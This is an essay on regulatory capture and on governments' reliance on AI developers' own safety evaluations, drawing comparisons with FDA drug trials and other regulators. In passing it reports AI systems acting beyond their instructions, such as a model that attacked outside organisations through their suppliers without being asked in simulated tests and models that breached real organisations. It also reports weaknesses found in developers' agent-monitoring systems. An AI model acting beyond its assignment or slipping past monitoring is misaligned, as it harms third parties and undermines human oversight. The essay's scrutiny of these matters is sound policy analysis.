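Before a company tests a new drug on people, it must show its trial plan, called a protocol, to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can stop the trial. The protocol sets out in advance what the trial will measure and how statisticians will analyse the results. Without one, a company could measure many outcomes and report whichever looked best. If a trial of a useless drug measures 20 independent outcomes, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking like a success, the chance that at least one does is 64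 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰).

When a drug company applies for approval, it gives the FDA results for individual patients as well as averages, and the agency's statisticians reanalyse them. Inspectors visit some trial sites and compare the company's data with patients' records. The company can't sell the drug if the evidence is inadequate, so it can't gain by withholding information from the agency. A polluting factory in Gujarat, by contrast, was already operating and stood to gain if the regulator didn't learn about its pollution.

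*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) shows how much a regulator's access to company information can matter. It compares the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with what medical journals published about them. The FDA considered 38 of the trials, or 51 percent, positive. Of the other 36, 22 were never published in a journal and 11 were published in a form that suggested success. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials were positive. Doctors and FDA reviewers both depended on the companies' experiments, but the reviewers knew which trials had taken place and what each had set out to measure.

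Officials who have these powers may not use them well. During a safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek, FDA inspectors found serious problems at the site of a doctor who had enrolled more than 400 patients and who later went to prison for fraud. In January 2003, FDA managers let an advisory committee consider the trial without telling it about the problems. The agency approved the drug in 2004. In 2007, after reports of liver failure, it withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses.

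The FDA also rarely inspects trial sites. In 2007, the health department's inspector general estimated that the agency had inspected about 1 percent of them over a six-year period. Even honestly run trials can miss uncommon harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has only a 26 percent chance of including at least one case.

### What makes supplied evidence trustworthy

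| System | Who picks the tester? | Who decides what to test? | What can the regulator check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German banks' models | The bank | The bank, within the regulator's rules | The model, before approving it |
| Gujarat audits, old system | The factory | The state | Little of the auditor's work |
| Gujarat audits, new system | Chance | The state | A random sample of readings |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, with FAA authorisation | Boeing proposed, the FAA agreed | Mainly the plans it had not delegated |
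| US drug trials | The company | The company proposes, the FDA can object | The protocol, patient data and trial sites |

An independent tester is valuable but not always necessary. Drug companies choose the doctors who run their trials, much as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors. The FDA can tolerate this because it agrees to the trial protocol in advance and sees the underlying data. The choice of tester matters much more when a regulator can do neither.

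Whether companies fund their regulator matters less than whether they can switch to another one. Drug companies' fees fund much of the FDA's review work, but a company that dislikes its reviewers can't take the same application to another US agency. Before the financial crisis, American lenders could choose between regulators. Kwak describes how one of them, the Office of Thrift Supervision, seemed to attract fee-paying institutions by promising lax regulation.

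A firm that cares only about money will report honestly when the penalty for a false report, multiplied by the chance that a check exposes it, exceeds what the firm would gain. If a false report is worth $10 million and checks catch half of such reports, a penalty above $20 million is enough. If they catch 1 percent, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion, which few regulators could impose. Drug regulators can manage with fewer inspections than this suggests because they choose the most important sites, and because a rejected drug may cost its maker billions in sales.

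The regulator also needs staff who can judge the evidence, and those staff need to see the results that are unfavorable to the company. An FAA engineer who understood how MCAS had changed would have seen the significance of Boeing's ten-second test, but could have done little with a summary that left it out.

All these safeguards work best when everyone agrees on what to measure, such as deaths, particles in the air or loans in default. They are much less effective if the company has also decided which dangers are worth measuring.

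## Regulators' reliance on AI developers' evaluations and threat models

Frontier developers choose most of the dangers they test for, design or commission most of the tests, and decide what the results mean. Governments rely largely on that work to learn what a new model can do. Testing whether models can help people make biological weapons is the clearest example, because developers, legislators and government testers all treat this as a serious risk, and several outsiders have examined how developers measure it.

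### One threshold from start to finish

Anthropic has two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. One concerns people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon, and the other concerns the production of new weapons. In one chapter of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the threat from new weapons, listed its own safeguards and assessed the remaining risk.

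Each threat model has a capability threshold, which Anthropic calls CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a digest of Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview, a model crosses CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a known weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe. Someone has to judge how much help is significant, because a test score alone can't show it.

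Outside specialists help Anthropic write the tests. According to the digest's page *SecureBio*, the biosecurity organisation of that name helped develop virology questions that include images, and worked with the consultancies Deloitte and Signature Science on long tasks that a model must plan and carry out. These specialists know far more biology than most AI researchers, but Anthropic decides what their results imply for its threshold.

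Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, since it could save even experts a lot of time. The company added classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and protected the model against theft. It then rated the remaining risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible". In June 2026, Anthropic stated in the system card for a later model, Mythos 5, that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, but Anthropic alone decided how much more help would have crossed that threshold. It also decides whether to release a model, and to whom.

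The same test results can justify different decisions, so it matters who makes them. Suppose safeguards cost 20, and a model that has crossed the threshold would cause expected harm of 1,000 without them. The public wants safeguards once the chance that the model has crossed it exceeds 2 percent (20/1,000). A developer that would bear only a tenth of the harm has a financial reason to add them only above 20 percent. If the tests suggest a 10 percent chance, an official and a developer could agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. Developers have sometimes been more cautious than this calculation predicts. Anthropic introduced its biological safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed them.

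Anthropic did not notice a gap in those safeguards for nearly a year. The classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people with access to these platforms generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company retroactively raised its risk rating for known weapons, though to no higher than "low".

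A regulator who had read the February report carefully would have made the same mistake as Anthropic, because no one could have told from the biology which traffic the filters covered. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the error, but outsiders learned of it only after the company did.

Developers also supply much of the evidence that people are trying to misuse their models. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse that included possible attempts to develop biological weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before release and found its examples "chilling". His review is a useful check, but Anthropic selected the cases, and officials outside the company cannot search its users' conversations for cases it missed.

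Some outsiders start from a different threat model. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the idea that the public is protected because untrained attackers lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and argue that assessments that count on tacit knowledge, or use inadequate benchmarks, may create a false sense of security. One explosives case cannot show how hard a biological weapon would be to make. Still, the assumption about tacit knowledge affects developers' conclusions, because a developer that gives it less weight will conclude that a weaker model has crossed CB-1.

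### What governments can see and demand

The European Union has the strongest powers. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) explain in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that under the EU's AI Act, the developer must evaluate a model with systemic risk, but the AI Office may also test it or appoint independent experts to do so. The EU can demand information, ask for safety measures, take a model off the market and impose fines. The Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess risks including chemical and biological weapons, and lets signatories define the levels of risk they will accept.

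The table follows the biological threshold through each system.

| | EU Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who describes the threat? | The Code names it; the developer works out the details | The law names it; the developer works out the details | The developer, within the law's terms | The institute, for its own tests |
| Who sets the threshold? | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
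| Who designs and runs the tests? | Developer, often with outside evaluators; the AI Office may run its own | Developer | Developer | The institute |
| Who interprets the results? | Developer, then the AI Office | Developer | Developer | The institute and the developer, separately |
| Who decides on release? | Developer, but the EU can withdraw the model | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| What does the government see? | A report on each model, and documents it requests | Frameworks, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports | Frameworks and incident reports | Whatever the developer agrees to share |
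| What can it demand? | Information, access for testing, safety measures, fines | Publication and reports, with penalties for violations | The same, plus audits from 2028 | Nothing by law |

The AI Office will struggle to use its powers without an accepted way of testing. Paskov and colleagues found in 2024 that no standards existed for these evaluations. Small changes in a question's wording or structure can change the score, and results on one science benchmark varied noticeably across ten runs. A precise test can also measure the wrong thing. For example, Meta tested its open-weight model Llama 3 by measuring how readily it complied with harmful requests, although anyone who downloaded the model could cheaply remove its safeguards. An official who wants to overrule a developer's interpretation will have to defend her own test against similar objections. Paskov and colleagues proposed a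 standing group of independent researchers to set standards and keep them current.

California can punish a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but not for setting too high a threshold in it. Illinois's audits will have the same limit if auditors check only whether a company did what it promised. Such audits could still be valuable. An auditor can check whether a filter runs on all of a company's traffic without forming an opinion about virology, so a competent audit could have caught the gap in Anthropic's safeguards.

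UK AISI and CAISI have the reverse problem, because they employ people who can design their own tests but can't require companies to allow them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary, and says that CAISI had tested its models' chemical, biological and cyber capabilities for more than a year. Anthropic likewise lists testing by the two institutes among its voluntary commitments. Either company could end the arrangement after a result it disliked. Doing so would somewhat damage its reputation, which may be why the agreements have lasted.

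### Measures that developers can change

Developers can change the safety frameworks they write. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it replaced its scaling policy with a version built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month that the new policy dropped the promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and explain material changes to their frameworks, but the state cannot reject those changes, so it enforces whatever commitments the current framework contains.

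Anthropic can argue that a pause by one company achieves little if an equally capable rival carries on. Its risk reports also gave outsiders more to criticise than a promise alone would have. But the company removed its commitment to pause just as its models were getting closer to the dangers that the commitment addressed, and it did not need any official's approval. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal check, can request an outside review of the August report but has not done so.

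OpenAI itself placed its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in the highest risk category of its safety framework. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, called Critical, for cyber risk. On September 1 it named Astra its first Critical model, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full capabilities for a small group of testers.

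A company trying to minimise its duties would be unlikely to rate its own model Critical, so OpenAI's classification is evidence against the simplest charge of self-serving measurement, though it also advertises how capable the model is. OpenAI's later judgement that its restrictions made a Critical model safe enough to release was more important, and no US official had to confirm it.

Developers have even more control over measures of automated AI research, where outsiders cannot observe the work. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best tests of its models' ability to do this research have saturated, meaning the models score too highly for the tests to distinguish between them. In September the company published another measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads". It put this share at under 1 percent in February and 26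 percent in August, and disclosed that it had used its own models to produce the ratings.

Let s be the true share of work that Claude leads, m the fraction of that work the rating model misses, and f the fraction of human-led work it wrongly credits to Claude. The reported share is then

r = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f.

The measured share (r) was below 1 percent in February, so the rate of wrong credit (f) can't have been much above 1 percent unless Claude was already leading a large amount of work that the rating model missed. If the error rates stayed the same, wrong credit could explain only about one of the 26 points in August, and most of the rise was real. But the error rates may have changed, since it becomes harder to say who led a project as Claude takes on more of it. If f had risen to 13 percent and the rating model missed none of the work Claude led (m = 0), a true share of 15 percent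 would also have produced a reading of 26 percent (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.13). Outside researchers could check this by rating a random sample of the same projects themselves.

### Where outside findings differed

In September 2026, UK AISI reported one of the most important additions to a developer's account. The Next Web described the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra attacked organisations outside its assignment through their software suppliers, without being asked, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

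OpenAI's Critical label concerned what Astra could do, whereas this test showed what it tended to do without instruction. The figure doesn't predict how often ordinary users would see such behaviour, because they use the model with classifiers on. The figure is more relevant to the company's internal use and to cases where someone steals or misuses the model.

CAISI has also found two security vulnerabilities that OpenAI missed in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's team at first thought that OpenAI's design made them harmless, but later developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. The public account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success. A company has less reason to publicise a test that found a problem it could not solve.

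The non-profit evaluator METR disagreed with Anthropic more directly. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed a "very low" risk of catastrophe. METR had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review, five passages that the company removed from the public report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines they had discussed.

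Hot Air alleges that the outside auditors are legally separate from Anthropic but "not functionally so". If that were right, METR should have endorsed the "very low" rating, but it did not. The personal ties Hot Air lists did not prevent METR from writing a critical review, though one such review can't prove that METR is independent in every case.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release in June 2026 but did not consider its estimates of the model's time horizon robust. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR had warned in May that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Such a warning is useful to officials, who might otherwise base a legal threshold on an estimate that the evaluator didn't trust.

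A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October, with a colleague from the research organisation Redwood Research, had the same outcome. A safety case that relied on either monitoring system would have been weaker than the developer believed.

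METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI operating outside their developers' control. It shows that an outside group can do more than review one company's claims. The group can choose the threat model and apply it to several developers at once, at least when they all agree to take part.

### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

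The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how the need for permission can affect a report. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which draws on Reuters reporting. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI removed non-public information from their report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments.

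METR and Redwood stood by their findings, said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and praised the access it eventually gave them. They also acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. The prospect of losing future access was enough to affect their choices without any offer of money or a job, although their account doesn't suggest that it changed the conclusions.

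Time was another constraint. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the team had so much material to review that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it considered less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

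In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's Altman promised to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The Indian Express reports that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

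Anthropic announced its first detailed agreement on October 15. It gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also describes three levels of access the company is developing. Evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish only at the lowest level, though it can still require narrow redactions at the other two.

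OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models. The table lists the best-documented terms at both companies.

| Evaluator and developer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to internal risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; METR can publicly question redactions |
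| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; selected models, alignment tests and staff | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
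| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models and systems | Will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The biological threshold receives some of the weakest outside scrutiny in the table. SecureBio helped develop tests for Anthropic, now reviews the chapter on biological risk, and can't publish its review without permission. Its expertise makes it an obvious choice, and Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights later. Still, readers of the review can't tell whether SecureBio would have published a harsher one if it hadn't needed permission.

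OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but objects that the agreements are short pilots, that evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR's assessment of misaligned behaviour covers only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader study.

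Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI also saw the agreements as a retreat. thezvi reports that they had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. Their dismissal may have made them judge OpenAI more harshly, but the published terms support their main point.

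As a safeguard, Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from asking for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The public would then at least know roughly where the gap in the evidence was.

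Payments from developers can also compromise evaluators' independence. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic expects evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the company and taking no funding from it. Yet the first embedded evaluator it named, Faculty, belongs to Accenture, which Anthropic is reportedly paying $1 billion. Faculty meets that expectation only if fees for evaluation don't count as funding. thezvi compares Goodfire's role at OpenAI to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire rejected the idea, which is evidence of its independence, but an evaluator has an unusual reason to please a client that might buy it.

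Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a published description of a model's architecture could help a competitor and details of a dangerous capability could help an attacker. But according to one of Reuters' sources, the same information may be necessary to judge the risk. Even a narrow contract can be open to dispute. When Anthropic let METR and two university laboratories study about 250,000 conversations with its models, it limited its review rights to privacy, harmful information, confidential material and "research accuracy", which could cover a disagreement about what the data show.

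More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Because the accord prescribes no testing method, each signatory can largely decide what compliance means. Amodei's November proposal would change this, because evaluators could come from the government or hold a government licence, as in bank supervision.

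### Which dangers reach the agenda

A developer can influence policy before any testing by persuading governments to focus on particular dangers. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic (2026) recommended near-term government action on the most serious risks from frontier AI, including duties for developers and public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. A legislature that used the document as its starting point would begin with catastrophic risks and might never reach discrimination, privacy or working conditions.

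Some critics think this focus serves developers. According to a summary by Tran and colleagues, Yew and Judge argued in 2025 that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favour AI companies. A broader version of the argument is that attention to future disasters draws officials away from existing harms that would be expensive for companies to correct. If the critics are right, developers can be expected to support safety rules that are voluntary or largely written by them, and to resist binding rules on present harms.

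Others think that dismissing catastrophic risk serves developers, because the most burdensome proposals, such as mandatory testing and the power to block a release, depend on taking that risk seriously. On this view, we would expect companies and investors to call the danger speculative, oppose rules against it, and prefer laws that regulate particular uses of AI but not the training of new models.

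Both predictions have some support. The White House Accord and the standards body that three developers are planning fit Yew and Judge's argument well. Europe's delay to its rules on high-risk uses fits it less closely, because the same law added new bans. The veto of SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed, fits the opposite view, as do investors' donations to campaigns for lighter regulation. Anthropic's November proposals fit neither, because they would give an agency binding power to block Anthropic's own models.

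Developers have different agendas, so neither theory can describe them all. A better test would compare one company's positions on both kinds of rule. If a developer supports binding tests for biological weapons and accepts binding duties on privacy or employment, Yew and Judge's argument doesn't apply to it. If it supports only the tests it already runs, the argument becomes much stronger.

Agenda-setting also occurs within the category of catastrophic risk. thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic's August risk report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models, although he understands the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough by themselves. Two weeks before the report, Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. An official who treated the report's core threat models as a complete list of serious dangers would have missed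 cyberattacks, which had already caused real incidents.

Companies can also propose whom a law should cover. Hot Air published a claim that Anthropic circulated sample legislation defining frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold and, by Hot Air's figures, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. Such a low threshold would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's assurance that his proposals apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies, but the EU uses the same one, and a separate revenue threshold could still exempt small firms. The computing threshold alone is therefore not enough to tell what the bill would do.

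The November 2026 study of public comments by Tran and colleagues is a rare measurement of who brings evidence on AI to US officials. Businesses' comments contained less evidence than those of any other kind of organisation, the opposite of what would be expected if businesses used comments to overwhelm agencies with technical information. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

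Tran and colleagues conclude that they found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Some details make the result less reassuring:

- Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses. Looking only at what companies file in their own names therefore understates the industry's contribution.
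- Just 38 organisations made about 55 percent of all citations to their own work. Thirteen were civil society groups and ten were businesses, so this habit was not peculiar to industry.
- About 42 percent of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review. When businesses cited their own research, the share was 64 percent.

The paper's discussion overstates its results when it says that business commenters most often refer to their own research. Universities' own research made up 40 percent of the works they cited, compared with about 16 percent for businesses.

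Counting citations also misses developers' greatest informational advantage, their unpublished test results. A company describing these results has no publication to cite, and officials can't check them against a journal. The study also excluded supplementary files attached to comments. Because agencies choose their questions before receiving comments, the data wouldn't show whether a company had already shaped the agenda in a private meeting. The study is good evidence that businesses don't dominate public comments with references, but it provides little evidence about their influence through private channels.

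### Dependence or cognitive capture

Governments clearly depend on developers for evidence about biological risk. Only Anthropic could have known which traffic its filters covered, and only it can search its users' conversations for signs of a weapons programme. There is much weaker evidence that officials have also stopped checking the developers' view of the danger, as cognitive capture would require.

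UK AISI published its unwelcome finding about Astra less than four weeks after OpenAI began to release the model. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that allegation yet, but an official who shared OpenAI's view of its own safety would probably not have made it.

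Thresholds are a harder case because California's legislators let developers set their own. The law's defenders openly accepted this dependence on condition that the government could verify what companies claim, though it could look like deference to the industry's view of the problem. Dependence would become cognitive capture if state officials began to treat a company's compliance with its own threshold as proof that its model was safe. That danger is greater in California than at UK AISI or CAISI because California has no comparable testing body whose results might contradict the company's.

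Officials and developers could also share a mistake without either persuading the other. Suppose Brent and McKelvey are right that biological assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge. Government institutes and developers recruit from the same small pool of specialists, so their tests might contain the same error. The public would be less safe than it believed, but this would be capture only if the industry's influence had caused the error. The institutes could make that easier to determine by publishing the assumptions behind their biological tests, without the dangerous details.

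## How to tell capture from legitimate influence

It is hard to prove that an industry caused a bad rule, because nobody can observe influence directly. Meetings, letters and donations leave records, but measuring their effect requires knowing what officials would have done without them. Coglianese makes this point in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review. He adds that no index ranks American agencies by how captured they are, although nearly everyone claims to see capture somewhere.

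### What an accuser has to show

Carpenter and Moss set a standard of proof that follows from their definition. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. State an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

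Carpenter and Moss call this the "gold standard" and think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines off US trunk routes for decades, comes closest to meeting it. At Senate hearings in 1975, a Justice Department official said that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the firms they oversaw. Even so, Carpenter and Moss find it hard to prove that pressure from the airlines produced the policy.

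Most accusations of capture rest on weak circumstantial evidence, such as a commissioner taking a job with a company a year after voting in its favour, or inspectors socialising with managers before an accident. Carpenter and Moss compare such facts to a bitter argument between a father and son days before someone murders the father. The argument is a good reason for police to question the son, but it isn't enough to convict him.

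People who allege capture also infer it from who gains. The economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that US workplace safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in Southern states, and concluded that regulation had become a "predatory device". Critics of AI safety rules reason the same way when they point out that audits burden startups most. Another economist, Roger Noll, explained that this proves little because every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them.

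Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, lists reasons other than capture why regulators' decisions might match an industry's wishes. Officials may be representing voters, they may have good reasons to treat firms differently, or the industry and the public may want the same thing. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer's research on US mine safety, which Moss and Carpenter describe, illustrates the first possibility. They found that political leadership and public attention affected enforcement, beyond any influence from the mining companies. Critics had blamed capture for lax enforcement between accidents, but it could also result from voters electing a pro-business government.

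### Why each part is hard to prove for AI

People disagree about what AI rules are for, so it is hard to say when a rule has moved away from the public interest. Experts named preventing harm as a goal of regulation in 15 of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted, and no other goal came up in more than seven. But "harm" covers very different things. A company might persuade officials to drop a duty to assess discrimination so that they can concentrate on biological weapons. Someone who wants regulation to prevent catastrophes may call this an improvement, while someone who cares most about fairness may call it capture, even if they agree on every fact about the lobbying.

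An accuser can reduce this problem by stating an account of the public interest before finding out who lobbied for what. Otherwise they may be tempted to define the public interest as the opposite of whatever the company wanted. Trying several accounts also helps, because a finding that holds under several is stronger than one that depends on a single goal. For example, removing outside audits from a law makes it worse for anyone who values harm prevention, transparency or accountability, and better mainly for someone who puts low compliance costs first.

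Whether an industry gains from a rule depends on what the rule is compared with. Coglianese imagines an industry that persuades a regulator to weaken a proposed standard so that it costs firms billions of dollars instead of tens of billions. The firms are better off than under the original proposal but worse off than with no rule. The public may also be better off if the original would have imposed costs far out of proportion to its benefits.

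Earlier drafts are often the best evidence of the rule officials would have made without the pressure, but they are imperfect because drafters may include more than they expect to keep.

Even a clear move towards the industry's position may have several causes. Suppose drafters start with a rule of strictness 8, a company asks for 3, and the final rule is 5. If legal advice alone would have brought the rule down to 6, the company's pressure explains only one point of the three-point drop. Whether one point out of three is an "appreciable part" is a matter of judgement.

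Researchers can also miss the difference between capture and persuasion. Susan Webb Yackee studied rulemaking at the US Department of Transportation between 2002 and 2005 and inferred capture where an industry participated disproportionately and consistently got what it wanted. Wallach objects that her data would look the same if businesses had made better arguments. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to read what the businesses said and judge whether it was right.

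### What the policy experts reported

Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in January and February 2024, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Mechanism | Interviews that named it (of 17) | An example from the interviews |
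|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would cost the United States an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with policymakers |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories that cannot afford enough computing power |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
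| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Claims that only the "builders" of AI understand its risks |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund candidates who share its views |

These counts show how often experts noticed or worried about each mechanism, not how well it works, and most of the experts did not think US policy was already captured. Because they chose from a list, some may have named a mechanism they would not have thought of themselves. Wei and colleagues also picked interviewees for their expertise and availability, partly through referrals, so the sample may not represent the field. Wei and colleagues deliberately left out ways in which industry influence might benefit the public.

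Agenda-setting came first, and it is also the mechanism that Carpenter and Moss's standard handles worst, because a company that shapes the question before anyone writes a draft leaves no earlier version to compare with the final rule. For example, a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where officials are as badly placed as a civilian disputing the military's statistics. But officials need technical details to write a workable rule, so a preference for discussing them is not suspicious in itself.

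The evidence on academic capture is similarly ambiguous. A researcher recalled asking a small group at a conference on fairness in computing how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a large share had. Yet the researcher described the same people as very critical of corporate influence.

Some of the answers are out of date. In early 2024, before the AI industry's political networks existed, experts treated donations as important in only four interviews, although another expert expected donations to become important. Only three interviews covered the use of regulation against competitors. One of those experts reasoned that AI companies were not yet commercially successful, which is no longer true of the leading ones. Another thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. That argument still has some force, since a compliance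 cost of $10 million would add only 1 percent.

### What the news articles contained

Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances of their 27 mechanisms in 100 news articles, but the count depends heavily on how they chose the articles. They drew 25 from a collection that the research team had shared with one another. The other 75 came from a systematic search for Reuters stories published around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second, and the revolving door in 24 percent and 5 percent.

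All 25 articles the researchers had saved themselves contained at least one mechanism, while 11 of the Reuters articles contained none. People who study capture naturally save stories about it, so the Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary coverage, though those articles also came from a search for AI policy stories.

Two people labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then resolved every disagreement through discussion, which can correct oversights, but a different pair might have settled on different labels.

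In one case, two annotators disagreed over whether a partnership between Mistral, a French AI company, and a German defence startup was economic coercion of a government. The team decided that coercion required an explicit threat and dropped the label. The narrower definition is sensible, but the case shows how easily a commercial deal can be labelled as capture.

Several of the 27 mechanisms, including exaggerating what AI can do, sponsoring events and complaining about unfair rules, don't involve any change in policy. A company that disregards copyright law may deserve punishment, but its conduct is capture only if its influence leads officials to tolerate the violation.

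Birhane and colleagues suggest using their results to form hypotheses about how the mechanisms affect regulation, and don't claim to measure capture. The list is useful for that purpose because investigators can use it to decide where to look.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a good case for applying the whole standard, because its drafters published successive versions and an earlier law defined its purpose. Work began in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the text, with comments from about 1,000 participants in four working groups. After three drafts and a missed deadline in May, the Commission published the final version on July 10, 2025, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* recounts.

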